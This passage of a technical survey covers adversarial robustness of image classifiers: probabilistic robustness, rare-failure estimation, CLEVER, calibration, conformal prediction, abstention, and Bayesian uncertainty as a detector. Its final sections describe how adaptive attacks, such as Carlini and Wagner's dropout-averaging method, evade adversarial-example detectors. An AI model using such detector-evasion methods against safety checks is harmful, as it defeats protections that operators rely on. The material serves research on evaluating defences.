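A network can therefore classify 99% of the ball correctly while an attacker who knows the direction needs only about 4% of the allowed distance to cause an error. Rossolini's directional noisy risk reduces this problem by biasing the noise towards a known attack. A tolerance of 1% also helps an attacker who cannot search but can retry, since 69 random changes give an even chance of at least one failure.

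Adversarial training, by contrast, usually helps with random changes too. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. In most cases adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for that purpose, whose main advantage was higher standard accuracy. This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 table above, where adversarial training is six points behind in the 99% column. Part of the reason may be that the adversarially trained network in that table has lower standard accuracy to begin with. It loses only two points between standard accuracy and the 99% column, whereas Robey and colleagues' network loses five and the ordinary one loses 15.

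*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) moves further from the worst case. It attacks each training picture several times and gives each attacked copy a weight proportional to $e^{-cL}$, where $L$ is the copy's loss, so copies with a higher loss count for less. With $c = 1$, two copies with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The paper derives these weights from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness under Gaussian noise, and reports that the method consistently improves this robustness. The weighting makes sense for noise, but it looks like a mistake against an attacker, who would use the high-loss copies that training now mostly ignores.

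### Estimating very small failure probabilities

If a network fails on one in a billion random changes to its input, plain sampling needs billions of draws to measure the failure rate. Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a sequence of common ones. Let $s$ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that the network fails when $s \ge 0$.

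1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the perturbation set and compute $s$ for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest $s$. The lowest value among them becomes the current level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again, then move each one by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes $s$ below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, and multiply the shares that survived each round.

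If six rounds each keep 10% of the inputs, and 30% of the next set are failures, the estimated probability of failure is $0.1^6 \times 0.3$, or three in ten million.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 safety properties could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Ten billion plain random draws per property took about three minutes and found no failure for eight of the 172. Splitting also worked on an image network with about two million weights, where exact verification was infeasible.

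The procedure would run forever on a network that never fails, so it stops and reports zero once the estimate drops below a preset threshold. In one experiment the threshold was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be the wrong choice when there is an effective adversary, because the probability of the failures may be below the threshold or even exactly zero.

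Splitting is still a reasonable black-box attack, since it needs only the network's scores to search for failures. The probability it estimates is much less informative about the risk from an attacker. The table for the flat boundary shows that an adversarial example can exist at 30% of the allowed distance even when this probability is below $10^{-63}$.

### The CLEVER score

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the distance to the nearest failure instead of the share of failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from the inequality behind Lipschitz certificates, which gives a safe distance of $g(x)/L$, where $g(x)$ is the margin over another class and $L$ is an upper bound on how fast that margin can change near the picture.

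In a network without a built-in limit, $L$ is the length of the longest gradient of $g$ anywhere in the neighbourhood, and CLEVER estimates it by sampling. It computes the gradient at 1,024 random points near the picture, records the greatest length, and does this 500 times. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record values, shows that the maxima of large samples can converge to only three families of distributions. CLEVER fits the one with a finite upper end, the reverse Weibull, to the 500 maxima and uses that upper end as $L$. For example, if $g(x)$ is 2, the longest sampled gradient is 7.5 and the fitted upper end is 8, the score is 2/8, or 0.25.

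For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a random wrong class as the target, the score averaged 0.30 in L2 distance and a strong attack needed an average distance of 0.65, so the score could plausibly be a lower bound. On Inception-v3, another image classifier, the score exceeded the distance at which the attack succeeded for up to 25% of the images, which a true lower bound cannot do. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small.

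Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, rounding each pixel value to one of about 256 levels. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is now zero except at the jumps. Random samples almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER measures a gradient of zero and rates the network as highly robust. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory without fixing the problem.

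Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that the score is a tool for designers, who know what their network contains and so can skip a staircase function such as rounding when they compute gradients. Attackers do the same to get around shattered gradients. With this change, coarse rounding of the pixel values lowered the average score of a 121-layer network from 0.36 to 0.26, so it no longer made the network look safer.

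This answers the objection for a staircase that the designer knows about. Goodfellow also complained that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails, for instance because of numerical rounding, and the reply does little to address that. The steep ramps show that CLEVER shares the weakness of the tail measures. It aims to estimate a worst-case quantity, but its samples will usually miss a steep region of tiny volume, and the fitted curve cannot be relied on to make up for that.

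### Guarantees without a known noise distribution

The tail mean and the failure probability both depend on the noise distribution, which is often a guess. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, Kishida (2025) assumes only that the input's mean and covariance are known, and bounds the tail mean for the worst distribution with that mean and covariance.

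A bound on the tail mean can be very cautious. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, with mean zero and an average squared distance from zero of 0.5. Squared distances cannot be negative, so the mean over the worst 10% is at most $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The distribution that reaches this value puts 10% of the inputs at a squared distance of 5 and the rest at zero. If the inputs were instead spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 centred on zero, which gives the same average, no squared distance would exceed 1, so the bound would be five times the true maximum.

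Kishida carries such a bound through a network by enclosing each ReLU in quadratic inequalities and checking the result with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The largest network tested has 64 inputs and 32 hidden units and classifies small images of digits. Kishida drew random inputs from six distributions with the mean and covariance of the images of a 6. The network made no errors on inputs from the normal distribution. It misclassified 5.7% of inputs from a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution, and its average margin over the worst 20% of those inputs was −0.09. Kishida expected the specification to hold for every distribution with that mean and covariance, so the negative margin may reflect sampling error or a gap in the check.

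Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, look for one number that describes a network over the whole data distribution. Their *tower robustness* is the probability of a correct prediction after choosing a picture at random and then a random point in its perturbation set. To bound it, they test on each picture whether the share of failures is at most $\kappa$, using a statistical test with error rate $\alpha$. If a share $P$ of the pictures pass, tower robustness is at least

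$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{P-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

A network that passes on every picture gets a guarantee of only 74% when $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1, but 97% when both are 0.01. An evaluator therefore gains nothing from loose settings, whereas a larger tolerance inflates the score under ordinary probabilistic robustness.

Mu and Lim also criticise estimates based on 100 random changes per picture, the number they attribute to Robey and colleagues. If the network fails on 1% of such changes, all 100 predictions will still be correct 37% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes at least 299 correct predictions in a row.

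On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the tail mean had the highest guarantee, above 90.6%, and the adversarially trained network came second with slightly over 80%. The guarantee is for tower robustness, which is average accuracy under random noise, so this ranking is not a reliable basis for choosing a defence against attackers. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, the network that scored 0.71% under attack correctly classified 93.77% of randomly changed pictures.

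Tail measures can still be useful against an attacker if an evaluator first finds the worst loss in each picture's perturbation set and then averages over the worst few percent of pictures. If the ten losses at the start were the worst-case losses of ten different pictures, the robust risk would be 0.8 and the mean over the worst two pictures would be 3.25. The second number is closer to the loss an attacker would achieve if they could also choose the starting picture.

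## How a network's uncertainty is estimated and used to abstain

All the measures above require the correct label, which a system in use doesn't have. Whether it answers or declines to answer (*abstains*) therefore has to depend on an estimate of uncertainty.

Uncertainty has two sources. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog, and more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, such as when its training set contains few hairless cats, and more data could reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the boundary between the two depends on the model and its inputs. A second camera might show clearly which animal is in the blurred photograph, so the same uncertainty can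 be aleatoric for one system and epistemic for another.

### Softmax confidence and calibration

The cheapest estimate is the highest softmax confidence, which the network computes anyway. For class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the confidence in class $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

with $T = 1$. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give confidences of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually check this by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Ordinary networks are often overconfident. The CIFAR-10 network trained in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) had an average confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 held-out pictures but classified 92.4% of them correctly.

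Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number, the temperature $T$ in the formula. The designer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on held-out labeled pictures. With $T = 2$, the 93.6% in the example becomes 73.6%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Abstention depends on wrong predictions getting lower confidence than correct ones, and temperature scaling does little to improve this. It can change which of two pictures has the higher confidence. Suppose picture A has one rival class 1 point behind the winner and another 10 points behind, while picture B has two rivals, each 2 points behind. At $T = 1$, B has the higher confidence (79% against 73%), but at $T = 2$ A does (62% against 58%). Such swaps have little effect in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot,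 2025) found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but left the quality of abstention almost unchanged.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be useless for deciding when to abstain. If a network is right on 90% of pictures and gives every prediction a confidence of 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help to find the mistakes.

### Averaging over several networks

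Other methods compare the predictions of several plausible networks. A *Bayesian neural network* replaces the single list of weights $w$ with a probability distribution over weights. The designer chooses a distribution before training, and the training data $D$ turns it into a new one, the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

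$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a network of useful size. A common approximation gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, which doubles the number of values to train, and then averages the predictions from several random draws of the weights.

*Monte Carlo dropout* is an approximation that takes less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Designers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same picture through the network many times and look at how much the answers vary.

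A *deep ensemble* is a set of ordinary networks, often five, that start from different random weights and train separately. The system averages their softmax confidences. Five networks take five times as much computation as one, both for training and for each prediction.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty, which they attribute to the variety of the members. Networks with different starting points reach substantially different solutions, whereas dropout and the usual Gaussian approximation stay close to one solution and so underestimate epistemic uncertainty. But Gillis and Trappenberg also cite work in which the advantage of ensembles shrank once the individual networks were properly calibrated, and they recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of computation.

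### Ambiguity and disagreement

With several networks, it is possible to separate predictions that are uncertain because each network is uncertain from those on which the networks disagree. The standard way uses entropy, which measures how spread out a list of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

A 50/50 split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. If $\bar p$ is the average of the confidences $p_1, \dots, p_M$ from $M$ networks, then

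$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which researchers interpret as aleatoric. The remaining term $I$ is the *mutual information* between the prediction and the choice of network. It measures how much the networks disagree, which researchers interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

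Here are three cases with two networks and two classes:

| Confidence in "cat" | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 70% and 30% | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |

The average confidence is 50% in every row, so the total entropy is the same in each case. In the first row, every network gives each animal a probability of about 50%. In the second row, each network gives one animal a probability close to 100%, but the networks differ on which animal, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the picture.

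The third row shows a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg discuss. The two networks still predict different animals, but almost all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric because neither prediction is confident. An alternative measure averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all ordered pairs of networks, including each network with itself. This gives 3.25 bits for the second row and 0.24 for the third. But the average has no upper limit, so a single network with a confidence near zero can dominate it. For example, confidences of 99.99% and 0.01% would raise it to 6.6 bits.

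If all the networks make the same mistake with the same confidence, the mutual information $I$ is zero, so a low value isn't evidence that the answer is right.

### Distance from the training data

A network can also give a confident prediction for a picture unlike anything in its training set. Distance methods look for such pictures using their *features*, the values that the last layer receives (512 in Gogulapati's network). A simple method measures the distance from a picture's features to the average features of the predicted class. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much each feature varies and how the features correlate.

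According to Gillis and Trappenberg, some distance-based methods match deep ensembles at recognising inputs from a different source than the training data, and they need only one run of the network. No method is fully reliable at this. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. With Monte Carlo dropout, the network's predictions for some of these pictures still had very low uncertainty.

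### From a score to a decision

*Selective prediction* turns any of these scores into a decision. The designer sets a threshold $\tau$, and the system answers if the score $g(x)$ is at least $\tau$ and abstains if it is lower. The *acceptance rate* is the share of inputs that get an answer. Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rate and usually also lowers the error rate among the answers, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. Gogulapati's 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures give these points on it:

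| Acceptance rate | Error rate, softmax confidence | Error rate, feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16% | 0.96% |
| 70% | 0.61% | 2.24% |
| 80% | 1.23% | 3.36% |
| 90% | 3.14% | 5.12% |
| 100% | 7.08% | 7.08% |

Abstaining on the 1,000 least confident predictions removes 425 of the 708 errors. A perfect confidence score would rank every error below every correct answer, so the error rate would stay at zero up to an acceptance rate of 92.92%. Rabanser and Papernot measure how well a network abstains by its distance from this ideal curve. Part of that distance is unavoidable because some pictures are ambiguous. Other parts come from a network that is too small, a score that ranks predictions badly, or data that differ from the training set.

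A threshold that worked on past data may have done so by luck. Gogulapati therefore chose thresholds using separate labeled pictures and a statistical upper bound on the error rate. One threshold accepted 845 of 1,000 such pictures, with 15 errors (1.8%). The upper bound was more than twice as high, at 4.04%, because it had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once with 95% confidence, but it still met the 5% target. On the test set, this rule answered 84.8% of the time with an error rate of 2.06%. With only 250 labeled pictures, the best rule that met the same target answered 70.8% of the time. The guarantee covers the long-run error rate on pictures from the same source, not any single picture.

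### Split conformal prediction

Another option is to give several labels when one would be too risky. *Conformal prediction* produces a *prediction set*, a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*. It works with any classifier, even a poor one, though a poor classifier will need larger sets. The split version uses labeled calibration pictures that played no part in training. With 99 of them and a coverage target of 90%, it goes as follows:

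1. For each calibration picture, compute a score that is high when the network does badly. A common choice is one minus the confidence in the true label.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$. In general, with $n$ pictures and a permitted miss rate $\beta$, take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$ in the sorted list, which here is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$.
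4. For a new picture, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one, and put every label with a score of at most $\hat q$ in the set.

If $\hat q$ is 0.7, the set contains every label with a confidence of at least 30%. A picture with confidences of 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog" gets the set {cat}, and one with 55% for "cat", 35% for "dog" and 10% for "fox" gets {cat, dog}.

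The proof's only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration pictures and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new picture's true-label score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the true label only if this score is above the 90th smallest calibration score, which requires a rank from 91 to 100 and so has a probability of 10%. Ties can only lower this probability.

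The added 1 in $n+1$ counts the new picture. It also prevents the method from ruling out labels when there is too little data. With eight calibration pictures and a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is set to infinity and every set contains every label.

A system can abstain whenever the prediction set contains more than one label, but the 90% coverage does not apply to the answers it gives. If half of the sets contain a single label, and these include every set that omits the correct label, 20% of the answers are wrong.

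In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) use the same procedure to predict whether a picture's label will survive six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. For each calibration picture, they measure how far these changes move the class scores and multiply the largest L2 distance by $\sqrt{2}$. The conformal threshold is a high quantile of these values, and a new picture passes if its top class score exceeds the second-highest by more than the threshold. The calibration pictures need no labels, because the procedure considers only whether the prediction is stable.

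With a permitted failure rate of 5%, 23% of the pictures passed on average, and at most 0.3% of the pictures passed and still changed label in any run. The network was right on 98.9% of the pictures that passed and 82.6% of the rest. This guarantee is much weaker than a certificate because it covers six fixed changes and tolerates some failures, but it takes only one run of the network per new picture.

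### Performance on ordinary data

On ordinary data, plain softmax confidence is hard to beat. Researchers often compare scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gogulapati's experiment, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.923 and feature distance 0.822. Combining distance with softmax confidence and entropy gave 0.881, so adding the distance made the AUROC worse. The experiment used one training run of one network and a very simple distance.

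Shin and Kim (2026) suggest in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that this is because the features vary mostly in directions that separate the classes, which softmax confidence already reflects. They therefore remove the 512 directions in which the features vary most, and measure how far what remains of a picture's features lies from those of correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class. Combining this distance with softmax confidence did at least as well as softmax confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted ImageNet data. Adding the distance helped most on natural shifts, such as drawings of objects or photographs from unusual angles, and where softmax confidence alone ranked errors badly.

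Deep ensembles can also improve on a single network's confidence. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 tests, an ensemble of five brought the curve closest to the ideal for both small and large networks. Kalita and Singh tried a version that needs less compute, in which the five members shared every layer except the last. The AUROC rose only from 0.851 to 0.854, presumably because the members had too much in common.

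A safety system that relies on Monte Carlo dropout to detect failures can do little better than chance. *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.536 for dropout on chest X-rays, against 0.780 for the Mahalanobis distance. Both figures come from a single network. They are not directly comparable with the other figures because the paper defines failures as the quarter of cases with the largest squared errors, whether or not the predicted label was right.

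### Performance on shifted data

Abstention tends to work less well when inputs differ from the training data, which is when it is needed most. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial corruptions, and on tissue images from a hospital that had not supplied any training data. The curve fell further below the ideal as the corruption grew stronger, because more of the errors had high confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg report that good calibration on ordinary data does little to predict which method will remain reliable under such changes. In the benchmarks they survey, ensembles deteriorate most gradually.

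Another way to estimate uncertainty is to check how stable a prediction is under small, harmless changes to the image. Kalita and Singh tested this with the same six mild changes, using a consistency score that combines how often the label stays the same with how little the confidence moves. On ordinary data, the score ranked errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of networks. For convolutional networks in which only the last layer was newly trained, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and the check took 8 to 15 times as long.

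The reason is that, as with Lipschitz certificates, a label changes only if the class scores move far enough to close the margin, and the margin is already known from the unaltered picture. A consistency check can add information only if the scores move further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same margin. At a fixed margin, the size of the movement separated wrong from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. Averaging the confidences over shifted and mirrored copies worked better than checking whether the copies' predictions agree. For networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, this average reached 0.939, compared with 0.920 for softmax confidence.

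Consistency did help when noise had corrupted the picture and inflated the confidence. On the four noise corruptions in the test, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. A slight blur was the most useful change, because it removes some of the noise, and a prediction that changes under the blur probably depended on that noise. But a combined score needed labeled examples of similar noise to exploit this. When Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on ordinary pictures alone, the gain on noisy pictures was only 0.009.

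A stable prediction can still be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one network predicted the same label after 91% of the mild changes but was right on only 63% of the scans. Its accuracy was low partly because the test set had a different mix of diseases from the training set. The network recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, a type of deposit that was rare in training, and its wrong predictions on those scans were as stable as its other predictions.

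The consistency score also separated ordinary images from images attacked with projected gradient descent. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. This attack did not take the score into account. An adaptive attack that also rewarded stability could evade detection, but its most evasive form changed the prediction on fewer than one in ten images.

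### An average guarantee and a chosen input

Calibration and conformal coverage are both averages over inputs. Suppose 90% of pictures are easy and their prediction sets always contain the true label, while the other 10% are hard and their sets never do. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee even though coverage on the hard pictures is zero.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration pictures and a 90% target, coverage with a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three points. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe stricter versions that reach the target for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. A guarantee for each input would be far more useful against an attacker, but they note that this is generally impossible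 without assumptions about the data.

Like standard accuracy, these averages need not hold for pictures an attacker selects, even if the pictures are unaltered. If 10% of prediction sets miss the true label, an attacker who knows the labels and can query the system will find a picture whose set misses its label after about ten tries. Similarly, among a million predictions with a calibrated confidence of 99%, about 10,000 are wrong, and an attacker can submit only the pictures that produce them.

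Changing the pixels makes it even easier to remove the true label from the prediction set, because the attack can lower the network's confidence in that label. Exchangeability with the calibration pictures no longer holds, because only the attacked picture comes from a search for failures. Robust versions of conformal prediction have to account for that search explicitly.

Softmax confidence fails in the same way. When Kalita and Singh attacked 14 undefended CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations limited to 8/255, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.023 for distinguishing ordinary images from attacked ones. An attacked image therefore had higher confidence than an ordinary one about 98% of the time, and a system that abstained at low confidence would have rejected the ordinary images first.

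## Whether Bayesian uncertainty exposes adversarial inputs

Softmax confidence fails under attack, but there is reason to expect higher epistemic uncertainty on attacked pictures. Almost every list of 3,072 pixel values looks like static. The lists that look like photographs fill only a thin part of the space of all such lists, called the *data manifold*. An attack changes the network's label but not what the picture shows, so Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that it must push the picture off the manifold. There is no training data there, so networks with different weights should give different answers.

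If this off-data hypothesis is right and the uncertainty estimate is good enough, a system could abstain on adversarial examples without any information about the attack.

### A theorem about ideal networks

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a Bayesian neural network with two ideal properties has no adversarial examples. They define an adversarial example as an input that the network labels with high confidence and that is either far from the training data, such as static classified as "cat", or a slightly altered copy of a confidently classified picture, labelled differently from the original.

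Suppose there are two classes and "confident" means a probability above 90%. The theorem then needs two conditions:

1. *The right invariances.* The network is certain of the correct label on every training picture, and on every version of it that a label-preserving change such as a shift could produce.
2. *Low confidence away from the data.* Around each of these pictures there is a ball of inputs on which the network stays confident. Outside all the balls, the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is above 0.47 bits.

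The balls exist because the network's output changes continuously. If the confidence is 100% at a picture, it must stay above 90% for some distance around it, and the label cannot change within that distance. Outside the balls, the proof uses the fact that total entropy is never smaller than mutual information. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so a prediction with more entropy than that must be less confident than 90%. Any input inside a ball therefore gets the same label as the picture at the centre, and the network is not confident about any input outside the balls.

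The first condition rules out networks that are robust but useless, since a network that recognised only its training pictures and rejected everything else would have no adversarial examples. Gal and Smith illustrate this with points on two concentric spheres, one for each class. If the network's answer does not change under rotation, one training point from each sphere is enough to classify both spheres correctly. Without that invariance, an ideal Bayesian network would reject nearly all the points it had not seen.

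The proof does not establish how wide the balls are. Two balls with different labels could be so close together that a small change to the input leads from one confident answer to another. So the theorem gives no protection at a perturbation limit such as 8/255 unless someone also shows that the balls are far enough apart.

### Why real networks miss the conditions

Gal and Smith stress that they did not prove such a network exists. For real photographs, nobody can list every change that leaves the label intact. They consider the second condition the main difficulty, because uncertainty under the usual approximations to the posterior rises too slowly away from the data.

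Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU networks can become more confident far from their training data. If all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing number, then beyond some point no ReLU switches on or off, so every class score changes linearly. Unless two classes tie, the gap between the top score and the next one grows without limit. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a softmax confidence of 73% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Pixel values cannot grow without limit, so the theorem concerns inputs beyond any possible picture. But it shows that a ReLU network has no built-in tendency to lose confidence with distance from the training data. Averaging several networks lowers the confidence only if they disagree about the label.

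Gal and Smith tested how close a real network can come to the ideal by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a simulation that draws weights from nearly the exact posterior but takes too much computation for large networks. They generated artificial digits from a known distribution so that they could calculate each picture's probability. The pictures became less probable as an attack on an ordinary network proceeded, as the off-data hypothesis predicts. The HMC network's uncertainty was higher on less probable pictures.

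An iterative attack with a limit of 0.2, on pixel values from 0 to 1, changed the ordinary network's label 97% of the time, while noise of the same size changed it 3% of the time. The attack changed the HMC network's label 32% of the time and noise changed it 23% of the time, so the attack was only a little better than noise. However, each step of the attack used the gradient of just one newly drawn network, and averaging over many draws at each step would probably have made it more effective.

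Monte Carlo dropout, the approximation that needs less compute, left what Gal and Smith call "holes", regions far from the training data where the network was confident about meaningless images. They built an attack that needs no gradients and finds these holes by searching a two-dimensional map of possible digits. The network confidently labeled 76% of the 15 images they made this way. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes.

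### Early results in favour

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues tested the hypothesis on ordinary image networks. They measured a network's uncertainty about each image by how much its predictions varied across 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. They also estimated how densely training images of the predicted class surrounded the image in the network's last hidden layer. A detector combining the two measures had an AUROC of 0.926 on handwritten digits and 0.855 on CIFAR-10, though they had trained it on examples of the same attacks.

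Their CIFAR-10 results already suggested that uncertainty may not reliably expose adversarial inputs. An iterative attack that stopped as soon as the label changed raised uncertainty for 83% of pictures, but continuing the attack well past that point raised it for only 4%. An attacker could therefore make the network less uncertain by running the attack for longer. The density measure still gave the right signal in that test.

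Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested four Bayesian methods on handwritten digits. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell and all three of their uncertainty measures rose, much as they did under random noise. But these experiments used the one-step attack, which cannot search for an input that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

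Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, tested iterative attacks on larger photographs of cats and dogs. They added dropout before the last layer of a ResNet-50 and compared total entropy with mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty. With perturbations limited to 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, total entropy had an AUROC of 0.07 for detecting one of the attacks, which means the network was nearly always more certain about attacked pictures than about unaltered ones. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.71. Smith and Gal took this as evidence that epistemic uncertainty is the right quantity to measure, because many unaltered pictures had high entropy due to their ambiguity.

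Smith and Gal also saw how an attacker could evade detection based on mutual information. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so any attack that makes that prediction confident enough also forces the mutual information down. The ideal network avoids this only because it is assumed to have high mutual information everywhere away from the data. They did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence.

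### Gradients that cancel out

Other researchers argued that Bayesian networks resist attacks even if nobody checks their uncertainty. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) studied how averaging over the posterior affects the gradient.

Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, where the correct output at $(x_1, 0)$ is $g(x_1)$. The data then cannot determine the slope $c$ in

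$$f(x_1, x_2) = g(x_1) + c\,x_2,$$

because $x_2$ is zero at every training point. A single network with a large $c$ is easy to attack, since a small step off the axis changes its output a lot. But if the prior treats $c$ and $-c$ alike, so does the posterior. The two slopes cancel in the average, and an attacker who follows the average gradient has no direction to go in.

The general argument has the same structure. A very large network with unlimited data fits the whole manifold perfectly, so its loss is zero everywhere on it and the gradient can only point away from it. For each such network, another fits equally well and has the opposite gradient. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025), by the same six researchers, describes the cancellation of these gradients in the earlier paper as a conjecture and proves it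 for infinitely wide networks whose data lie in a flat subspace.

A zero gradient at the original picture falls far short of showing that there are no adversarial examples. The theorem covers only points on the manifold, but projected gradient descent usually starts from a random point nearby, where the average gradient need not be zero. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that in a network of ordinary size, the average may be tiny and still have a useful sign, and the one-step attack uses only the sign. The effect also resembles gradient masking.

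Their experiments still seemed to show real protection. They trained more than a thousand Bayesian networks on digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Among the networks trained with HMC, the more accurate ones were also more robust to the one-step attack, the reverse of the usual trade-off. A gradient-free attack called ZOO also did worse against Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones, but it estimates the gradient from the outputs at nearby points, so a vanishing gradient can make it fail too.

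### Ten detectors under adaptive attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers, including Feinman and colleagues' two measures. Some detectors used a second neural network to recognise attacked pictures, and others used statistical tests or checked whether the prediction changed under blurring or dropout. Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against up to three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one with full knowledge of it, and one who knew the method but not the trained parameters. The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten detectors.

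The density measure failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker who did not know about it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a higher density score than the original image. This seems to contradict Feinman and colleagues, who found lower density after their attacks. The difference may come from the attack, since Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change measured by L2 distance.

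Dropout uncertainty was much harder to beat. It detected 75% of the standard attacks on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner first tried to fold the uncertainty into a single objective for the attack, but the detector still caught 60% of the results. Their second attempt went as follows:

1. Draw several copies of the network, each with a different set of units switched off, and keep them fixed.
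2. Compute how far each copy is from giving the chosen wrong label.
3. Change the picture to reduce the average of these distances.

If an adversarial input makes all the random copies of the network agree on the wrong label, a new random copy will probably agree too, and the measured uncertainty will be low. An attack that used this succeeded 98% of the time. To evade the detector on digits, the attack had to raise the average L2 size of the change from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to visible. On CIFAR-10, the change had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but at 1.1 it was still invisible.

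Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence in the study that was "not completely broken", and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. Randomisation made attacks harder, but it did not stop them on CIFAR-10 within the usual perturbation limits.

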